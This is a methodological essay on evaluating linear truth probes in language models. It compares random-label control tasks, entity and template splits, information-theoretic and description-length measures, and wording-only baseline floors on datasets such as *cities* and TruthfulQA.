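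The highest score that a probe can be expected to reach on the coin-toss labels depends only on how the data is split. Let s be the share of test statements whose entity also occurs in the training data. A perfect memorizer gets all of these right, because the test label is the label it saw in training. For the remaining statements, the coin left no trace in the training data, so any prediction is right with probability one half. The expected ceiling is therefore

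s × 1 + (1 − s) × 1/2 = (1 + s) / 2.

Hewitt and Liang state the equivalent for words, which is the share of test words that occur in training plus chance accuracy on the others. Reaching this accuracy doesn't require hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which criticizes control tasks, describes a lookup table that solves them optimally with no learned weights. It returns a word's training label if the word occurred in training, and the most frequent label otherwise.

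Take a dataset of 400 cities with four statements each. Every city has one true and one false statement about its country, and one true and one false statement about its continent. A random statement split puts 1,200 of the 1,600 statements into training and 400 into the test set. A test statement's city is missing from training only if the other three statements about it also landed in the test set. The probability of that is

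399/1,599 × 398/1,598 × 397/1,597 ≈ 0.015,

which amounts to about six of the 400 test statements. So s is about 0.985, and the ceiling is about 0.99. With an entity split, 300 cities go into training and the other 100 into the test set. Then s is 0 and the ceiling is 0.5, whatever the probe.

More generally, if each entity has m statements and a share f of all statements goes into training, s is about 1 − (1 − f)^(m − 1). Marks and Tegmark's *cities* has two statements per city and an 80% training share, so the ceiling is about 0.90. Their *sp_en_trans* has only one statement per Spanish word, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false. Assigning one random label per Spanish word is therefore the same as assigning one per statement, and because no test word occurs in training, the ceiling is 0.5.

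In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two Pythia models at 19 stages of the models' training. Five of their 12 tasks were to predict how common a token or short token sequence is, and in these tasks no sequence occurred in both the probes' training and test data. The control probes therefore could not predict the labels of the test sequences. Their R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was negative throughout, so subtracting it raised selectivity above the real probe's own score. Selectivity is no more useful with two labels and an entity split, because it is then on average the real score minus 0.5, as it is for a plain shuffle.

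An entity split prevents the probe from using memorized facts about test cities, which is better than measuring how much it could have used them. A researcher who splits by city does not need a control with one random label per city. But the same countries appear on both sides of the split, so the probe can still learn a control with one random label per country.

### When a high control score counts against a truth probe

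In part-of-speech tagging, a word is a strong clue to its tag. "Walk" is often a verb, and a probe that can memorize a random tag for "walk" can also memorize "verb". A high control score therefore shows that the probe could get its score on the real task largely by memorizing words, with little use of grammar in the representation.

Well-made truth datasets prevent a probe from scoring well by memorizing a label for each entity. Each of the 400 cities above has two true and two false statements, so identifying the city doesn't help predict whether a statement is true. The lookup table would score about 0.99 on the random labels but slightly below chance on the real ones, because holding out a true statement leaves more false than true statements about the same city. Suppose a probe scores 0.95 on both the real and the random labels. Its selectivity is zero, so it looks discredited by the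 standards of tagging. But memorizing a label for each city cannot have produced the 0.95 on the real labels, so a high control score does not by itself discredit the real one.

Two of the tasks in Wang and colleagues illustrate this. One was to predict how far a word is from the word it depends on, and the other was to predict its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend largely on context, whereas the control required only the word's identity, which a linear probe can easily read from the hidden state. Selectivity was negative at all 19 stages in both models, but this did not mean that the models represented no grammar. Selectivity rose steadily as the models trained while the control scores hardly changed, so the real probes were evidently detecting more grammatical information.

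The control score matters a great deal in other datasets, most clearly when all statements about an entity have the same truth value. This can happen when the dataset repeats a single fact per entity, for example in paraphrases or translations, or when the researcher takes hidden states from several tokens of each statement. The real label and the control label are then both functions of the entity. If copies of the same fact appear in both the training and test data, a probe can score highly on either label by memorization, and only the part of the real score that exceeds the control score needs another explanation.

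Uneven base rates are a milder version of the same problem. Suppose that three quarters of the statements about half of the cities are true, and three quarters of the statements about the other half are false. The dataset as a whole is balanced, but a probe that has memorized whether each city's statements are mostly true or mostly false is right 75% of the time without using the country. A real score of 0.78 would then be weak evidence of anything beyond memorization if the control showed that the probe could memorize labels by city. If the control score were 0.52, memorization would be a much less likely explanation.

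One can find out which situation applies by testing the lookup table on the real labels. The table predicts each test statement's label from the majority of training labels for the same entity, so it needs no language model. Wang and colleagues did this for a two-label task in which a probe predicts from the beginning of a sentence whether the coming verb will be singular or plural. Their control tied the random label to the last token before the verb. A lookup table based on that token alone predicted the real labels with an accuracy of 0.847, against 0.669 for always guessing the majority. Memorizing by token could therefore account for a good part of a high score in that dataset, so the control was worth running. If the lookup table had scored 0.669, a control tied to the last token would have revealed little about the real result.

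Balancing true and false statements about each entity does not rule out every form of memorization. A network could learn from a true training statement that Baghdad goes with Iraq, and then reject a held-out statement that puts Baghdad in China. Balance does not prevent this because the network uses the combination of city and country. A control that assigns one random label to each city does not test for this either, because it requires the probe to recognize Baghdad but not to relate it to anything else in the sentence. A probe could therefore score poorly on the control and still learn the pairings from the real labels, or score very well and be unable to learn them. The second case could occur with a linear probe, which is poorly suited to learning pairings. An entity split is a better safeguard against this kind of memorization.

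### Choosing the unit

The unit of the control (what gets a single random label) should be whatever the probe might plausibly use as a shortcut. It must recur in both the training and the test data, and the real labels must be split unevenly between true and false for at least some of its values. It doesn't have to be the subject of the sentence.

In *cities*, the country is the more worrying candidate for memorization. It comes immediately before the period where the probe reads, and it is easy to detect from nearby hidden states. When Marks and Tegmark took hidden states from the last word instead of the period, they sometimes found that statements ending in "China" formed their own cluster, regardless of truth. If they had drawn the false countries evenly from the list, a probe could have memorized whether each country's statements were mostly true or mostly false and applied that to new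 cities, so splitting the data by city would not have prevented the problem. A control that assigned one random label to each country would have shown whether the probe could do this.

Marks and Tegmark's own sampling removes this imbalance on average, but not for each country. A country with two listed cities has two true statements, but the number of false statements that name it varies by chance. The expected number is two, but about one time in seven there are none. Countries with many listed cities are proportionally much closer to balance. The remaining imbalance is probably small, and could be measured with a lookup table by country.

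The same reasoning applies to other datasets. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* creates false statements by giving a subject an answer that is true of someone else, so "United States Marine Corps" may end a true statement about one person and a false statement about another. Each subject is balanced between true and false statements by design, but an answer may not be, depending on how the replacements were distributed. The answer is therefore a better unit for a control than the subject.

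One can also toss a coin for each combination of a city and a country. In *cities* alone, every combination occurs once, so the ceiling on control accuracy is 0.5. Adding Marks and Tegmark's negated version of each statement makes every combination occur twice. The two statements always have opposite real labels but the same control label. Memorizing a label for each combination would then help on the control task and hurt on the real one, so a probe that did well on both would have to be doing more than memorizing those labels.

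### One coin per template

Researchers often combine several templates, or sentence patterns, in one dataset. Giving each template its own random label, as one might with entities, works badly for reasons unrelated to truth.

With k templates, there are only 2^k ways to assign the labels. Two of them are constant, because they give every template the same label, and leave the probe nothing to distinguish. The rest come in mirror images with "true" and "false" exchanged, which are equally hard for an ordinary linear probe. So there are 2^(k − 1) − 1 controls that differ in substance:

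| Templates | Labellings | Constant labellings | Controls that differ in substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 64 | 2 | 31 |

*Cities* alone has only one template, so it has no template-level control. Adding the negated statements gives two templates and exactly one control, in which statements with "not" get one label and statements without it get the other. A probe only has to detect the word "not" to learn this control. If a fair coin decides each template's label, both templates get the same label half of the time. A probe can then reach 100% accuracy by always giving the same answer, and AUROC is undefined, so a researcher should reject such assignments or label exactly half of the templates "true".

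Adding templates increases the number of possible labellings but does not make any one of them hard to learn. The truth data in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* covers 37 relations, from birthplaces to political parties. With one template per relation, there would be about 137 billion labellings, but the probe would have to memorize only 37 labels. It would have many training statements for each template and thousands of numbers per hidden state. Statements with the same template share most of their words, so their hidden states should be easy to recognize as a group. Under a statement split, practically every template occurs in training, so the ceiling is 1.

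The control score will thus be close to 1 for almost any probe, and selectivity will be zero or negative even for an excellent truth probe. If each template has as many true statements as false ones, this low selectivity is uninformative, because recognizing the template doesn't help predict the real labels. If the templates are unbalanced (say 70% of the negated statements are true and 30% of the others), recognizing the template does help, but one hardly needs random labels to measure how much. The lookup table's accuracy gives the answer directly, 0.70 in this case, and shuffling the real labels within each template shows how much a probe gains from the same imbalance.

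Holding out whole templates would make the control harder, but the probe would not have seen the test templates' random labels in training, so its accuracy ceiling would drop to 0.5. There is no middle ground like the one word types provide, where the control is learnable in principle but difficult in practice.

### Two labels instead of 45

Results from part-of-speech tagging do not transfer to truth probes, even if the unit that gets each random label is well chosen. Two labels are easier to memorize than 45. A fair coin flip carries one bit of information, while a choice among 45 equally likely tags carries 5.5 bits (somewhat less in Hewitt and Liang's control task, which made common tags more likely). For 400 cities, the probe has to store 400 bits. An English newspaper corpus has far more than 400 distinct words, and many more than an ELMo vector has dimensions, so a linear probe cannot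 fit each word's label independently.

With 400 cities and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, some linear probe could fit any random labeling of the cities if each city contributed its own fixed vector to the hidden state and these vectors were in general position. The probe's score on held-out statements would then depend on how much the rest of each statement interferes. The hidden states for "Baghdad is in Iraq" and "Baghdad is in Asia" share something that identifies Baghdad, but they also differ, and a probe trained on a few statements per city may rely on the differences. The control score may therefore fall below its ceiling of 0.99. In effect, it measures how prominent the city is in the hidden state at the probed position.

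Results from Hewitt and Liang's second task, predicting which word each word depends on, hint that a control with fewer options can lower selectivity. Words depend on other words at many different distances, so a random tag would have made no sense as a control. Instead, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A network with default settings scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on this control, for a selectivity of −0.7, compared with 4.5 on tagging. The real task was also harder than tagging, and the probe read the entire sentence, so the small number of options may explain only part of the difference.

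Having two labels also rules out limiting rank, one of the best ways to restrain a linear probe. Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity to 33.0 by limiting the rank of a matrix with 45 weight vectors, but a truth probe based on logistic regression has a single weight vector, so its rank is already one. Researchers can still restrain it with a stronger penalty on large weights, less training data, or fewer input dimensions. However, using less training data also lowers the share of test entities that the probe has seen. This reduces the highest control score it can reach, so its score may fall even if it memorizes as readily as before.

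### Positions in a chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* ran a structured control and a within-group shuffle on the same probes, so the two can be compared on real data. The experimenters had a language model solve problems step by step and saved the hidden state at every token it wrote. They then copied one of these states into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled the state 1 if the second run produced the correct answer and 0 if not. A linear probe had to predict this label from the hidden state, so its target was whether the patch succeeded rather than whether a statement was true. The experimenters trained a separate probe for each combination of 25 tasks and two models, and always tested it on questions that were absent from its training data.

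States from early in the chain succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored above chance by estimating a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there. Position is a nuisance variable, like a city or a template. Splitting the data by question does not remove it because it recurs in every question.

The structured control gave each position one random label, drawn to match the overall success rate, and applied it to all states at that position across questions. The within-position shuffle reassigned the real labels among the states at the same position, so each position kept its exact success rate. The average AUROC over the 25 tasks was as follows.

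| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Selectivity against the random position labels averaged 0.221 for the LLaMA model and 0.197 for the Qwen model. Against the within-position shuffle, it averaged 0.284 and 0.263. The figures differ because the controls measure different things. The AUROC of 0.615 on random position labels shows that these probes can memorize arbitrary labels for positions to some extent, whether or not this helps with the real task. The shuffle's AUROC of 0.552 shows that the probes gain little from the positions' actual success rates. The shuffle is more relevant to the suspicion that prompted the controls.

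The difference can be large on single tasks. In one, the Qwen model had to track three objects that people swap with each other. The probe's AUROC was 0.802, and its selectivity was 0.091 against the random position labels but 0.270 against the shuffle, which implies control scores of 0.711 and 0.532. The probe was good at memorizing labels by position, but position hardly helped it predict which patches would succeed. Reporting only the position control would have made a respectable result look doubtful.

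The order was reversed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Qwen model's probe had a selectivity of 0.262 against the random position labels and 0.209 against the shuffle, so its control scores were 0.539 and 0.592. The probe could exploit the real success rates more easily than it could memorize random labels, plausibly because the success rate changes gradually along the chain, whereas random labels jump from one position to the next, and neighbouring positions probably have similar hidden states. A low score on a structured control therefore does not guarantee that the probe made no use of the unit, since arbitrary labels may just have been harder to learn than the pattern that the real labels follow.

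The two controls would differ much more on the 400 cities. Shuffling the real labels within each city leaves it with two true and two false labels, so the probe has no difference between cities to learn. Giving each city one random label, with the same data and statement split, allows a control score of up to 0.99.

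## The case for other measures than the random-label gap

Label shuffles and structured controls both change the labels while keeping the probe and the hidden states the same. Several critics prefer to keep the real labels and change something else, such as the information the probe receives or the unit used to measure its success. Most of them were concerned with probes for grammar, and some of their arguments apply better than others to probes for truth.

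### Removing information instead of labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to the combination of structure and randomness in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. A control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, so the task hardly resembles language. A lookup table solves the task best, so preferring probes with high selectivity means preferring probes that are bad at memorizing. The paper questions this preference because learning a language also involves memorizing many words.

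Hewitt and Liang could answer that a task only memorization can solve is exactly what they wanted. But the disagreement goes deeper, because the paper has a different idea of what probing is for. It treats a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property T, such as a word's part of speech, and a hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state. Researchers can't compute H(T | R) directly, but they can compute a probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. With enough data, the cross-entropy is never smaller than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower limit on the information the hidden state carries about the property. The best probe gives the highest such limit. On this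 view, asking whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task poses a "false dichotomy", and researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

The paper's replacement for a control task is a control function. It leaves the real labels alone and replaces the hidden state R with c(R), which lacks some of R's information. The quantity of interest is the gain,

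G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

Processing a hidden state cannot add information, so the true gain is never negative. For part-of-speech tagging, c replaces a word's hidden state, which depends on the sentence, with a vector that is the same for that word in every sentence. The gain is then the information about the tag that comes from context.

The experiments used a multilingual version of the language model BERT and covered eleven languages. For each estimate, the experimenters trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a tag was 3.61 bits. Knowing BERT's hidden state reduced it to 0.23 bits, and knowing only the word's vector from fastText, an existing set of word vectors, reduced it to 0.39, so the gain was only 0.16 bits. The gain was 0.41 bits when fastText was replaced with arbitrary vectors that,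 at the start of training, carried no information beyond the word's identity. The result therefore depends a good deal on the choice of c. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For Turkish, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, so the probes were far from perfect.

A control function for a truth probe could keep only the city or only the country from each statement. If each city appears in equally many true and false statements, the city alone gives no information about truth, so the probe's gain over the city control equals all the information about truth that it extracts.

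The paper itself proves the main weakness of this approach. Two different sentences almost never produce identical hidden states, so a perfect probe could reconstruct the sentence from them. The hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and the gain measured with perfect probes would depend on the language being studied, not on the model. The problem is worse for truth, because geography settles whether Baghdad is in Iraq, so the statement fixes its own label. A perfect probe would find a full bit of information about truth in any network that keeps different statements apart, including one with random weights. Only imperfect probes can reveal a difference between models. The paper concludes that researchers should work out how to measure ease of extraction, but it does not attempt this.

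*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) tries to reconcile selectivity with gain. When both are measured in cross-entropy, their errors have very similar forms, so they ought to favour the same probes. The paper's experiments support this only weakly. The rank correlation between selectivity (in accuracy) and gain (in cross-entropy) was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. The correlation between selectivity in accuracy and selectivity in cross-entropy was no higher, at 0.13, 0.06 and 0.06. Changing the unit of measurement apparently reorders the probes about as much as changing the control does, so debates over controls should also consider the unit.

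### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure a probe's performance in bits. They imagine someone sending a dataset's labels, in as few bits as possible, to a person who already has the hidden states. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. If the probe gives two possible labels equal probability, sending the correct one takes one bit. If it gives the correct label 0.95, sending that label takes 0.07 bits, but if it gives the wrong label 0.95, sending the correct one takes 4.3 bits.

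The recipient doesn't have the trained probe, so the total, called the description length, has to cover the probe as well. Voita and Titov do this in two ways:

- The variational code sends the probe's weights. Weights that need high precision cost more.
- The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without compression, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender uses this probe to encode the next portion, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats with portions that roughly double in size.

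A probe that needs many weights has a long variational code, and one that needs many examples has a long online code. With either method, a regularity that is harder to learn has a longer code, even if the final accuracy is the same.

They tested this on Hewitt and Liang's tagging data and the ELMo model, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's word vectors before they include any context. Accuracy is in per cent and code length in thousands of bits. A code that treated all 45 tags as equally likely would need about 5,100 thousand bits.

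| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Selectivity is negative on layer 0, where each word has a single vector. That vector is enough to determine the word's random tag, but its real tag also depends on context. The real tags still took little more than half as many bits to encode as the random ones, presumably because similar words tend to have similar tags and the probe could learn this from few examples. On layer 1, the accuracies on real and random tags differ by less than 6 points, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long as the code for the real ones.

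Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe sizes and other settings that made the gap visible. Description length requires less searching, because the score already includes a penalty for a large probe or a large training set. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probes of one or two hidden layers, each with 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of the ten cases, but description length was never shorter for the random tags. The variational method also chose the probe's size, since it prunes units during training. On layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Description length also changed little with the random seed, whereas the seed changed which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy.

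These arguments give good reason to replace accuracy as the measure, but hardly any to drop random labels. A description length of 96,000 bits is hard to interpret on its own, so Voita and Titov compare it with the description length for random tags or for a model with random weights. One could measure description length instead of accuracy and still use the control task.

There is also less evidence for tasks with two labels. Their study included one, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, and used it to compare ELMo's trained layers with random ones. On the second layer, the online code was shorter for the trained model (55,000 bits against 65,000), but the variational code was shorter for the random one (54,300 against 56,800). On the other six tasks, both codes were shorter for the trained model. Truth datasets are also much smaller than the datasets in that study. With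 1,200 training statements, 0.1% is about one statement, so a researcher would have to choose different portions, and the result may depend on the choice.

Nor does the online code help a plain shuffle detect memorization. It encodes each portion before the probe has trained on it. If the labels are fair coin tosses and the probe gives probability p to "true", the expected cost per label is

−½ log₂ p − ½ log₂(1 − p),

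which is at least one bit and equals one bit only when p is ½. A probe that always gives 0.95 to one of the labels pays 2.2 bits on average. The code for shuffled labels can thus be much longer than one bit per statement, but the excess measures how confident the probe has become about noise. For memorization, the random labels still have to recur.

### How much the model contributes to a control score

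A model that has never seen random labels cannot encode them, but a probe's accuracy on them may still depend on the model. *Probing via Prompting* tested this with GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, and three ways of predicting parts of speech. The first two were logistic regression and a neural network. The third had no separate classifier. It placed 200 artificial tokens before the input and trained them so that GPT-2's own next-token prediction gave the tag, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The experimenters ran all three on the real tags and on a control task, then repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

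| Method | Trained model, real tags | Trained model, random tags | Random model, real tags | Random model, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

With the trained model, prompting scored 74.48% on the control, the highest of the three methods, and so had the lowest selectivity (19.80 points). Judged by selectivity alone, prompting learns the most by itself. But with the random model it scored only 7.66%, close to the 6.58% from always guessing the most common tag, while the neural network scored 45.71%. If prompting learned so much by itself, it should also have scored well with the random model, so much of the 74.48% must have come from the trained model.

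Prompting is an extreme case, because the artificial tokens influence every layer and it is hard to separate the probe from the model. The two ordinary probes are a fairer test. Their control scores fell by 24 and 13 points, so the trained model helped them too, though less.

Linear truth probes have a similar problem. One can demonstrate it by putting "Alice:" before half of the statements in *cities* and its negated version, and "Bob:" before the rest. A statement's label is 1 if it either starts with "Alice:" or contains "not", but not both, and 0 otherwise. This label, the exclusive or (XOR) of the two features, has nothing to do with truth, and a language model has no obvious use for it. It should also be hard for a linear probe to learn. The four combinations of speaker and negation are like the corners of a square, and XOR gives opposite corners the same label, so a linear boundary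 that uses only these two features gets at most three corners right, or 75%.

Linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B learn labels that combine the speaker with the presence of the word "not" almost perfectly. With the model's weights scrambled, a linear probe can still detect the speaker and the word "not" separately, but it does not exceed 75% accuracy on the combination. The trained model must therefore add something that makes the combination easy to read. The same has also held for other arbitrary pairs, such as whether a text contains "true" and whether it contains "banana". It may not hold everywhere, since a preliminary attempt on another model, using the speaker and the sentiment of product reviews, did not exceed 75%.

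A linear probe can use combinations of cues if the model has already computed them. This undermines a common reason for trusting linear probes, which is that they can only add up simple cues. A high control score may therefore reflect how the model combines features, even if the probe is as simple as possible.

Selectivity compares two scores on the same hidden states, so its defenders can argue that whatever makes labels in general easier to read should raise both. This argument is only partly convincing, because a trained model may help with one task more than the other. It is stronger when selectivity is used to track changes during training. Wang and colleagues looked for the point in a model's training where selectivity rose most steeply. Control scores were high on two of their tasks but stayed nearly constant, so they hardly affected where the steepest rise occurred.

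### Cues that disappear along with the labels

For truth probes, a simpler and more important objection than any of these is that the gap can't distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects something correlated with it. Suppose true statements in a dataset tend to contain a certain word, and a probe reaches 90% accuracy by detecting it. After a plain shuffle, the word no longer predicts the label, and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%, a gap of 40 points. A probe that detected truth with 90% accuracy would have the same gap. Tossing one coin per city to assign labels doesn't help either, because the coins are as unrelated to the word as they are to truth.

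Researchers often draw stronger conclusions from the random-label gap than it supports. In *Knowing Before Answering*, probes on 13 models scored between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones. The paper infers that the probes depend on "meaningful evidence-state labels". *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets high selectivity in much the same way. But a classifier without access to hidden states could pass either test if the wording predicted the labels.

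Surface features can predict the labels in popular truth datasets. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examines a version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models answer truthfully, with one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. A logistic regression given only six surface features of each answer, including its length and number of negations, was right 68.9% of the time. Shuffling the labels would have reduced its accuracy to about 50%, so a gap of 19 points is possible without any language model. Swapping labels within each pair would not have exposed the problem, because the two answers to a question differ in these same features.

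Garg gives a starker example from outside the study of truth. Probes on a Llama-2 chat model identified a user's age group from a conversation with 98% accuracy, while always guessing the most common of the four groups gives 25%. Shuffling the labels would have produced a gap of about 73 points, but a classifier that received only the words of the conversation also reached 98%.

### Wording-only floors for truth datasets

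Garg measured the same kind of floor for eleven of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. He described each statement by its words, pairs of adjacent words, and runs of two to four characters, giving more weight to rarer ones. He then trained a linear classifier, a neural network and two classifiers based on decision trees to predict truth from these descriptions. He chose the classifier that performed best on part of the training data and scored it once on the test data. The classifiers had no information about geography or Spanish except what they could get from the training statements.

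| Dataset | Wording-only accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *cities* | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
| *cities*, negated | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |
| *sp_en_trans* (Spanish–English translation) | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| *sp_en_trans*, negated | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 |
| *larger_than* | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| *smaller_than* | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Two *cities* statements joined by "and" | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Two *cities* statements joined by "or" | 0.53 | 0.48–0.59 |
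| Statements about companies | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Common claims | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |
| *counterfact* (assorted facts) | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 |

The floor for *cities* is no better than guessing, which suggests that Marks and Tegmark's careful choice of false countries worked. Balanced data can push such scores slightly below one half. The common claims clearly contain a cue, with a floor of 0.62. The evidence is weaker for the Spanish translations, because their higher floor of 0.65 has an interval so wide that it barely excludes chance.

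The number datasets, *larger_than* and *smaller_than*, consist of comparisons such as "Ninety-two is larger than sixty-one". A linear classifier can solve these from the words by giving "ninety" a positive weight and "than ninety" a bigger negative one, and likewise for the other numbers. This works because the comparison is a sum of one contribution from each number, whereas the match between a city and a country can't be split into separate contributions in this way.

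A probe might score 0.99 on both *cities* and *larger_than*, 49 points above a shuffled-label baseline in each case. Compared with a baseline that uses only the statements' wording, the same probe would have a gap of 53 points on *cities* and zero on *larger_than*. The *cities* result would therefore deserve much more trust, but the random-label gap would not show this difference.

However, a score that only equals the floor doesn't settle whether the model represents the property. The conversations about age were written to reveal the user's age, so a model could represent age well and still leave a probe no room to outperform a baseline that uses only the words. Two scores of 0.70 may also rest on different evidence, if the hidden state has lost some cues in the wording but contains other information about truth. Conditional probing, a 2021 method on which Garg draws, addresses this by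 training one classifier on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state together. If the second does better, the hidden state adds information that the baseline lacks.

The quality of the floor also depends on the classifiers used to estimate it. A stronger classifier might find cues that these four missed, so Garg treats his floors as lower estimates. Including non-linear classifiers was sensible, because a language model may compute combinations of cues that a linear probe can read but a linear classifier on the text couldn't form.

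### Floors under transfer

Training on one dataset and testing on another makes it much harder to succeed by relying on wording, since a cue in the first may be missing from the second. Garg trained his wording classifiers on the same datasets as Marks and Tegmark's published mass-mean probes, then tested them on the same datasets as those probes. A mass-mean probe uses the direction from the average hidden state of false statements to that of true ones.

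| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only (95% interval) | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *larger_than* and *smaller_than* | *sp_en_trans* | 0.49 (0.44–0.55) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| *cities*, plain and negated | *sp_en_trans*, negated | 0.50 (0.45–0.55) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| *cities* | *cities*, negated | 0.35 (0.32–0.37) | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| *larger_than* | *smaller_than* | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.07 | 0.55 |

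The first row is the table's best evidence for a truth direction. Number words don't help with translating Spanish, and the wording classifier scored at chance, but both probes were 97% accurate even though they had trained on the two datasets with the highest wording floors. A probe evidently doesn't have to rely on a giveaway in its training data. Combining the datasets probably helped here, because "ninety" at the start of a statement favours "true" in one and "false" in the other.

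A probe trained on *larger_than* alone has no such protection. Every cue that it can learn from the words predicts the wrong label in *smaller_than*, which is why the wording classifier got every statement wrong. The 13B model's probe did almost as badly, scoring 0.07, as one would expect if it had learned to detect a big number followed by a small one. The 70B model's probe scored 0.55, which is far above zero, so it can't have relied mainly on that cue. But that score is also close to guessing, so the probe hadn't learned to detect truth either.

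The floor of 0.35 for negated cities has a different origin and deserves less weight. The selected classifier, which was based on decision trees, had memorized some of the city-country pairs, and every memorized pair gave the wrong answer after negation. It was selected on unfamiliar pairs, where no classifier could do much better than chance. With the linear classifier, the floor would have been 0.47. The 70B probe's score of 0.37 therefore matches the floor partly by accident, but it is still well below 0.5, as were the early-layer scores that Poulis and colleagues found on negated statements. The 13B probe's score of 0.75 is too high for either the wording or chance to explain.

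Where a floor is near one half, Garg also divides the probe's gain over the floor by the distance from the floor to a perfect score. In the first row this is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. He doesn't compute it for the last two rows. When the cues invert, a probe measured from a floor of 0.00 would get credit for guessing, so he compares the scores directly with chance and with the floor.

Some misleading cues are not in the wording. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained probes on exchanges in which the true answer was always the answer the task prescribed, so a probe could fit the labels by learning to read either truth or the prescribed answer.

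### Using random labels and wording floors together

Defenders of random labels can accept all of Garg's numbers, because a shuffle and a floor can each catch mistakes that the other misses. A shuffle tests whether a score could have arisen without any connection between labels and hidden states, while a floor tests whether that connection could run through the text.

A floor does little to catch errors in the procedure. Vicidomini's scan of all layers raised the average best AUROC for shuffled labels to 0.588, but a wording classifier has no layers to choose from. If that classifier had scored 0.50 on the same data, a probe result of 0.59 with the real labels would have looked like evidence that the hidden states encode truth, and only the shuffled labels would have shown that it was luck.

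A shuffle can also control for a known cue if it preserves the cue's connection with the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* did this by shuffling labels within each position. All 50 of the paper's main probes still beat their shuffled counterparts, so the success rate at each position can't account for their scores. For TruthfulQA, one could shuffle labels among answers with the same number of negations. But the researcher has to think of the cue beforehand. A wording classifier can find cues that the researcher didn't think of, but only if they are in the text and it can learn them.

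The two are easy to report side by side. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* plots its probes' scores alongside scores from probes trained on shuffled labels and from classifiers that use only runs of three to five characters from the text. It also includes probes on hidden states randomly projected down to 64 dimensions, but warns against treating these as a chance baseline because the projected states keep some of the original information.

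## Computing the gap with two labels, and why controls can score below one half

A random-label gap depends heavily on what one subtracts. Let R be the probe's held-out score on the real labels, and C the mean of its held-out scores over several draws of the control labels. The plain gap is selectivity,

R − C,

and a normalized version divides it by the distance between the control and a perfect score:

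(R − C) / (1 − C).

If the scores are accuracies, the normalized gap is the share of the control's errors that the real probe avoids. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard called it "probe error reduction" in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021). They used it for probes that predict quantities, such as a city's coordinates, but kept the plain gap for a task with two labels (whether two countries share a border). *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) divides the gap by C instead, and gives values above 0.5 as an example of a high result. With two balanced labels and a control at 0.5, the real probe reaches 0.5 on this measure with an accuracy of 0.75.

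### One probe, three gaps

Suppose a truth probe has an accuracy of 0.95 on the real labels, and three researchers each run a different control on it.

| Control | C | R − C | (R − C) / (1 − C) | (R − C) / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among statements | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One random label per city, statement split | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| One random label per template, statement split | 1.00 | −0.05 | undefined | −0.05 |

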